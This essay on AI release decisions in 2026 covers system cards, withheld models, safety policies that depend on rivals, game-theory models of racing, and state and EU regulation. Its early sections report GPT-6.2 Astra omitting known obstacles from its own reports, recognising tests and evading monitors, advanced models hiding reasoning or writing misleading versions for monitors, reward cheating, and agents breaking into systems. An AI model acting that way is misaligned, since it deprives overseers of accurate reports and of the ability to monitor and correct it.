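OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) cautions that similar scores could hide worse behavior, because the new model showed more signs of recognizing tests and was better at evading monitors in some of them.

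OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did worse than its predecessor at reporting its actions, then released a model that also did worse on one form of honest reporting. So OpenAI can't have required a new model to do at least as well as its predecessor on every measure. It may have judged that leaving out an obstacle matters less than giving a false account of an action, or that GPT-6.1 Astra's combination of faults was the problem. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI fixed and how much it decided to accept.

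Outside testers also found a misuse problem in the new model. SecureBio, which had tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, got access on October 26. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when the separate biology filters were turned off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all of the released product's safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would probably have protected the public anyway, but the update restored a second layer of defense before launch.

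### Who should decide

Scientists mostly welcomed the cancellation, but several did not want OpenAI to make such decisions alone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford called the cancellation "great news" but asked for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits and thought that less changed the more companies talked about slowing down.

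Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But carmakers have to meet safety standards set by others. Baronchelli also noted that the published information did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but thought it reckless to rely on any private company to keep making such decisions. Even if OpenAI remained careful, competitors could take advantage of its delays. A regulator with access to the test results could have required OpenAI to explain why GPT-6.2 Astra passed, though it might have made the same decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

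### Models that never leave the company

By November the debate had moved from individual releases to whether companies should release their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

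The sources worried more about controlling the models than about misuse. Models that learn from rewards become better at cheating to get them, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. The sources were anonymous, and it is unclear from the article how many employees share their view. But the technical concern is credible, because OpenAI itself reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

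An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company was responsible for its models from the start of training, including when it used them itself, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

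One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products built with them, for example in science or mathematics. This would help prevent misuse, but it would do much less about a model that ignores limits. The July break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, and early versions of Mythos Preview misbehaved while only Anthropic's staff were using them.

A company that keeps a model to itself also gives up less than it appears to, because it loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one while its competitors and the public go without. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts delay only if the company also slows its own progress. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September did this, but its refusal to sell GPT-6.1 Astra did not. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, treats internal use as a separate stage that needs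 its own alignment tests and close monitoring. This is sensible, but OpenAI still runs the tests and judges the results.

Outsiders would also learn less about models that developers don't release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a long system card, which critics criticized in detail and OpenAI corrected within a week. When OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave the public a short explanation. The voluntary government review in the June executive order is timed around an upcoming release, so a developer that never plans to release a model has less reason to request a review.

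## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all published safety policies that make their precautions depend partly on what competitors do. A company that holds back a capability loses sales, and it may protect nobody if a rival is about to sell the same thing without safeguards. But a company that can relax its rules when a rival behaves badly offers the public less protection as the danger grows.

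### What the four companies wrote

Anthropic seems to have been the first of the four to write such an exception. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a capability threshold without equivalent measures and put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government for regulation.

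Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. It wrote that its own adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them too. The framework gave no test for deciding when rivals had done too little.

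Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger. Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, a model reached the "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If attackers could already carry out that attack with another company's model, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it. A rival's release could therefore lower the rating of Meta's model without Meta making an exception to its policy.

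OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is the most detailed. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release such a system. The full policy also covers rivals that have developed one without releasing it, which would be much harder for OpenAI to confirm.

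| Policy | What rivals do | What the company may do | Limits it set itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and argue for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Hold off adopting its own | No specific test |
| Meta, February 2025 | Make the same attack possible | Rate its own model as less dangerous | The rating itself depends on existing tools |
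| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements for that capability | No meaningful increase in risk, a public acknowledgment, and stronger safeguards than the rival's |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing in particular | Continue without meeting its own recommendations for the industry | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |

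OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival would raise the risk everywhere and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. To avoid a "race to the bottom", the company added the requirement that it stay more protective than the rival.

Rivals' conduct can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the company's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. This is part of the ordinary review, so OpenAI does not have to announce it. If a competitor is careless with such a model, the group could accept safeguards that it would have considered too weak the year before.

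Fortune reported that critics singled out the clause as soon as OpenAI published it. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the whole document demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and reached the conclusion in their title. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one, but objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

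These criticisms apply to more than the rival clause, which is one of the more specific parts of the framework. If OpenAI used the clause, outsiders would at least find out. OpenAI has apparently never announced such an adjustment. When it said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, it cited the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability, not a competitor. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the document dated from December 2023. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but the evidence about Astra came first.

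### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained a stronger promise than any of these. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Pausing remained the rule even after the 2024 footnote added an exception for cases where rivals were careless.

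Anthropic dropped that rule on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which each party's sensible choice leads to a worse result for everyone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had contributed to the decision.

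Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it still plans to keep its filters on chemical and biological weapons even if no other developer has such filters. But it says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the industry alone. Those recommendations include securing the most dangerous models well enough to stop the best-funded governments from stealing them.

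An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the promise to delay. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company makes three commitments:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
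| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The promises also don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are closely matched and one is careless. If four of Anthropic's five closest rivals had excellent safeguards and the fifth had none, the promises would not require Anthropic to delay. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

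Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from any AI company were worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

This criticism has force because the promise to pause mattered most when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the main reason it would. Anthropic also gave up the promise because of a forecast, admitting that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

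Anthropic's best defense is that a company shouldn't keep a promise on its website if it no longer intends to follow it. Changing the policy in advance gave critics and lawmakers time to respond, whereas breaking it in the week of a launch would not have. That makes the change more honest, but it does not replace the protection people thought they had. Anthropic offered more information instead: public safety goals, reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside reviews of some of those reports. These would make a bad decision easier to notice but would not stop it.

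The company amended the policy four times by July, but none of the amendments restored the old promise. On April 2 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Five days later it announced that it would not sell Mythos Preview. Later in April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

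OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow Astra, as its framework required, makes the comparison more awkward for Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* contrasted that decision with Anthropic's retreat. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Yet Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview even though no rule required it to. So, at least that year, a company's written policy did not reliably predict what it would do. Both companies also had an unusually capable model when they held back, so these cases are little evidence of what either would do if it were behind.

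### If a rival would cause the harm anyway

The argument for following a rival changes one number in the earlier example. In that example, waiting gave up 30 units of benefit to prevent 900 units of possible harm, so waiting was better if the chance of misuse was above about 3.3%.

Now suppose that two-thirds of the harm would happen anyway because a rival is releasing a similar model. Waiting can prevent only a third of the 900 units of harm, or 300. The break-even chance rises to 30 ÷ 300, or 10%. A developer that puts the chance of misuse at 5% would have waited without the rival but now releases.

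The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that only criminals can use the rival's model as a substitute. If honest users could also get two-thirds of the benefit from the rival, the public would lose only 10 units by waiting. The break-even chance would then be 10 ÷ 300, or 3.3% again. Something like this happened with voice cloning, which legitimate customers could buy elsewhere.

A developer will see this differently, because it still loses sales when customers go to a rival. When a company says that holding back would be pointless, it may therefore be treating its own losses as losses to society. The case for following a rival is stronger if the company's product does something valuable that the rival's does not, such as finding flaws that the rival's model misses.

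The calculation also becomes circular if two developers make it about each other. Each assumes that most of the harm will happen through the other's model, so each decides that waiting would achieve little. Both then release their models, and each can cite the other's release as proof that its assumption was correct. They might both have waited if each had expected the other to do so.

### A game with two developers

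A simple game shows why good intentions may not be enough to prevent this. Two developers have built the same capability and must each decide whether to wait for better safeguards. The numbers stand for everything each developer cares about, including profit, reputation and the harm it wants to prevent.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
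| **A releases** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by releasing and 8 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing and 2 by waiting. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both release and get 4 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had waited.

A promise does not solve the problem in this version, because A does better by releasing even if it believes B's promise to wait. A penalty for releasing solves it if the penalty is larger than 2. With a penalty of 3, releasing alone is worth 7 instead of 10, and releasing together is worth 1 instead of 4. Waiting is then better whatever the other developer does. A law, or an agreement that developers can enforce, could impose such a penalty.

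The game changes if releasing alone is worth only 7 to begin with, perhaps because customers distrust a company that rushes. A developer now prefers to wait if it expects its rival to wait (8 rather than 7), but still prefers to release if it expects its rival to release (4 rather than 2). Both waiting and both releasing are therefore stable outcomes. A mutual promise to wait is enough to reach the better one if each side trusts it, because neither gains by breaking it.

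Waiting makes sense for A only if it is fairly confident that B will wait too. If A thinks there is a chance *q* that B will wait, waiting gives A an average of 2 + 6*q* and releasing gives it 4 + 3*q*, so waiting is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. That level of confidence is harder to reach with more developers. If A had five independent rivals and was 90% sure that each would wait, the chance that all of them would wait would be only 59%, which is below two-thirds.

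Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors resembles a promise in this second game. Anthropic offers to be cautious if its competitors are, and it asks for strong evidence because misplaced trust could do serious harm. Companies can also match each other's precautions without a formal agreement. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). By the end of November, Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

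Threatening to follow a careless rival might deter it. Suppose A releases first and B follows halfway through the period. A gets 10 for the first half and 4 for the second, an average of 7, which turns the first game into the second game. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a rival clause. But the threat works only if the rival expects a fast response and would lose enough from it. OpenAI's clause requires careful confirmation before any change, which is sensible for safety but weakens the threat. If the threat fails, the public faces two unsafe releases instead of one.

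In the game, each developer chooses only once, knows the payoffs, and has just two options. Real companies face each other again with every new model, so they can reward or punish each other later. They can also offer vetted access instead of choosing between full release and none. The payoffs also reflect only what the developers care about. If most of the harm falls on other people, two companies could both be satisfied with an outcome that is terrible for everyone else.

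### Races and the most optimistic developer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a larger contest, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A higher safety level slows the team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster, which would harm every team equally.

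The danger depends partly on how much the teams dislike losing, which the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy to see a rival win safely as to win itself. At 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each chooses

*safety = importance of skill ÷ (number of teams × enmity),*

up to a maximum of 1. "Importance of skill" measures how much differences in ability affect the race compared with cutting corners on safety.

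If the importance of skill is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety. In this model, a race becomes much safer if the losers expect to share in the winner's success.

Knowing more about rivals' abilities can increase the risk of disaster. If every team knows every team's skill, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. Any more safety would make it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows any team's skill, including its own.

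This result fits Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead. It also raises a doubt about Anthropic's argument for competing, which is that the world would be less safe if careful developers fell behind. In the model, an additional team makes all the others less careful. But the model's teams are identical, so it can't show whether an unusually careful company would do more good than harm by competing.

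The model fits a race for one decisive invention better than it fits ordinary AI products. In it, only one team wins, every precaution slows a team down, and each team sets its safety level once. In practice, several companies can sell similar products, and a dangerous product can hurt its maker. Some precautions may also help a company compete. For example, Fable 5's filters allowed Anthropic to sell it to the public.

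In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, but that several conditions make cooperation easier. In terms of the two-developer game, cooperation is more likely if the payoff is above 8 when both wait, below 10 for releasing alone, above 2 for being the only one to wait, or below 4 when both release. High trust also helps. Their suggestions included joint research on safety problems and more outside oversight of development, which would let companies check whether their rivals were keeping their commitments.

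Developers that all want to protect the public may still disagree about the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member most optimistic about it effectively decides for all.

Suppose the true chance of misuse is 5%, so every developer in the original example should wait. Each makes its own estimate, which is typically wrong by about one percentage point in either direction. About 5% of the time, a single developer would estimate the chance at less than the break-even figure of 3.3% and release by mistake. With ten developers, at least one would release by mistake about 39% of the time. If all ten acted on the average of their estimates, they would almost never make this mistake.

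These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to make similar errors, and comparing estimates would help much less. If the group is too cautious, deferring to it may also block something useful that one developer had judged correctly.

The curse is strongest for open-weight models, because one release can give everyone permanent access. In an early example, most of the groups able to copy GPT-2 held back, but two graduate students published a version. Rival clauses can extend the curse to hosted models when one developer releases a model because it underestimates the danger, and more cautious developers then cite that release as a reason to lower their own safeguards.

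### How long a withheld ability stays scarce

All these arguments depend on how soon another developer will offer the same capability. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on one test just over two weeks later, but it was a hosted model with safeguards. A criminal would gain more from an equally capable open-weight model.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a wider set of benchmarks and put the general gap at about three months in early December. Because the two estimates used different tests and dates, they don't prove that open-weight developers were slower in hacking than in other subjects. But the cybersecurity estimate is probably more relevant to a company that withholds a hacking model.

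At that rate, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview would have arrived in October or November 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public after 63 days, about a third of that time. Competition from open-weight models was therefore not a good reason to end the wait in June, though competition with OpenAI for customers may have been.

The gap can be used to estimate how much of the harm would happen anyway, instead of guessing two-thirds. Suppose the harm in the example is spread evenly over the year after a release, and an open-weight substitute would cause just as much harm once it arrived. If the substitute takes four months, two-thirds of the harm happens anyway, which gives the break-even chance of 10%. If it takes six and a half months, the share falls to about 46% and the break-even chance to about 6.2%.

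A developer that puts the chance of misuse at 5% would still release, but by a narrow margin. It would wait if the substitute were more than eight months away, or if much of the harm would come early, before people had repaired their software. In the second case, more of the harm would occur before the substitute arrived, when withholding still made a difference. A gap of six or seven months is therefore long enough to make some delays worthwhile, but too short for a company to rely on withholding alone.

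Benchmark gaps are an imperfect measure of scarcity. A model can match another's average score without matching its best results, and a skilled criminal may need only one kind of exploit. A capability may also be less scarce than the gap indicates, because criminals can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards or buy access through a middleman instead of waiting for an open-weight version.

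### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers of open-weight models can also hold back capabilities. The Chinese AI company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights early the next month. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

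The new model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made (48 of 57.5 points). Its failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can usually try again. The new model was still a far better hacking tool than the old one.

OpenAI had a similar experience when it cut biology text from gpt-oss's training data. In Moonshot's case, the likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general programming ability. A model that is good at programming can find mistakes in software even if its training data included few examples of attacks, and Moonshot could hardly remove programming from a model meant for programmers.

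The restraint may have achieved more than the average score shows. If the removed material mainly taught the model to build working exploits, the 9.5 points it lost could come partly from some of the most dangerous tasks. The effects of removing data also tend to survive later retraining better than refusals do, but anyone who wants to put back material about cyberattacks can find it easily.

Moonshot seems to have given up little. In December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model by Raschka's calculation, so the company kept its lead while becoming somewhat safer. Security teams that wanted to run the model privately lost some help with legitimate testing, and nobody has measured how much. In the two-developer game, Moonshot found an option between waiting and releasing that kept most of the reward for releasing, though most of the danger remained.

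Moonshot gave up some performance to limit misuse, which does not fit the picture of careless rivals behind the American companies' clauses. The case also shows that one of OpenAI's conditions could require little in practice. OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival it cites, but almost any hosted model with filters and account checks is better protected than one that people can download and alter. If OpenAI cited an open-weight model to justify lowering its requirements, it could remove many of its safeguards and still meet that condition. The main remaining limit would be OpenAI's own judgment that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

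## From company promises to common rules

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nobody outside the company could make it keep the promise. Governments have tried to make such promises harder to drop, first by getting many companies to make the same pledges and later by basing laws on the companies' own policies.

### The record of voluntary pledges

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and report publicly on what their models could do. None of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a dangerous model. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

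*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

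OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did best on labeling AI-made audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them got full marks because they made no models that generate audio or images.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. This commitment matters a great deal for withheld capabilities, because a thief who copies the weights can use what the company withheld. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the other results better. No company got full marks, so the five that scored above zero had at most two points out of three each, and the average could not exceed 21%.

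A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, which doesn't prove the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The study also can't show what companies would have done without the pledges. All 16 described their models' capabilities, for example, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway. It does show that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what they had promised, and the White House had created no way to check the rest.

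The pledge that 20 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to real restraint. They agreed to set limits on risk in advance, publish them in a safety policy, and not develop or release any model they could not keep within those limits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a policy.

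The policies that did appear left a lot undecided. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare twelve of them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Nuclear power is a harsh standard for such a young industry, but a policy that combined the best practices already found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more. Most of the policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

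A newer audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Seven outside experts also graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its reviewers share many of its concerns. The grades therefore depend partly on the reviewers' outlook. The finding about pauses is more solid, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

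### Laws built on the companies' policies

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these larger companies to publish a safety policy and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, including models they never sell.

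SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release. If a company's own policy forbids a release and the company goes ahead anyway, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is less than one day's revenue for any of the larger companies. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what counts as a violation, and vague policies make it even less clear.

A company can also weaken its policy, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore allow a change like Anthropic's retreat from pausing, but it prohibits a company from ignoring a promise that is still on its website. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to promise less, since the prohibition applies only to commitments they have made.

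The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some of the misuse that has led companies to withhold models. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step would probably fall outside the definition. Anthropic's policy had a similar gap when the company withheld Mythos Preview.

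SB 53 is stricter on biological weapons than the policy Meta published in 2025. The law excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere, but only if the source isn't an AI model of this kind. A company would therefore still have to assess the danger in its own model even if a rival had carelessly released a model that posed the same danger.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that dropped the ban and largely copied California's approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute, describes both states' laws as much lighter than SB 1047,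 the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York requires faster incident reports than California, within 72 hours.

The European Union goes further than either state. Its AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety policy and to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the legal duties in some other way.

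The European developer itself makes the first judgment about risk and doesn't have to wait for approval. But the European Commission can later require it to restrict or withdraw the model. Neither state law gives anyone that power.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers above 10^26 calculations; most duties need over $500 million in revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations |
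| Can it stop a release? | No | No, though the first version could have | Developers must hold back if they find the risk unacceptable; under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| May a company weaken its own policy? | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must inform the AI Office and still meet the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
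| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | In use; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August |

A developer with $10 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $300 million in Europe and up to $1 million per violation in California. Only the European fine is likely to affect the timing of a major launch.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the most advanced models, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. CSIS recounts that legislators in California and New York included outside checks in their bills but later removed them. A company in Illinois can still write a weak policy, but independent auditors will also judge whether the company follows it.

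### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace all three state laws, and SB 53 explicitly gives way to any federal law that overrides it. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws he considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House published proposals for Congress to override state AI laws, summarized in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

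In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a more detailed plan. Their draft bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also covers independent verification and whistleblower protection. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

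Supporters of an override say that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Congress that states had more than 1,000 AI bills pending and that California and New York should not decide policy for the whole country (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). This complaint is fair for AI law in general but weaker for the laws discussed here, because they cover few companies and have similar requirements. CSIS sees the states as useful places to test rules that Congress could copy.

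By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any of these laws. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws.

### The September calls and the White House accord

In September 2026 some of the industry's leaders asked for more than published policies. AI agents had been breaking into systems without permission, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted to let safety measures catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reported that they played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

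Huang and Zuckerberg had a reasonable point, since a company that finds its own model unsafe can hold it back without asking anyone else to. Their position also suited at least Nvidia, because a slowdown could reduce demand for its chips. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents thought slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

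Trump refused to slow anything down. Instead, on September 29, he signed an accord at the White House with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Duball gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord set no dates, so officials met the companies again on December 3 to agree on some.

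| Step in the accord | What the companies do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and behavior, and keep models from hacking into systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal oversight | Give a team of employees enough authority to make the controls work | Form the team by December 31 |
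| External audit | Have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31 |
| Board review | Have an independent committee of the board examine the results | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31 |

The accord has no legal force and no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". However, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (CP24, 2026) quotes a line from the text that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg described the accord to reporters as a start.

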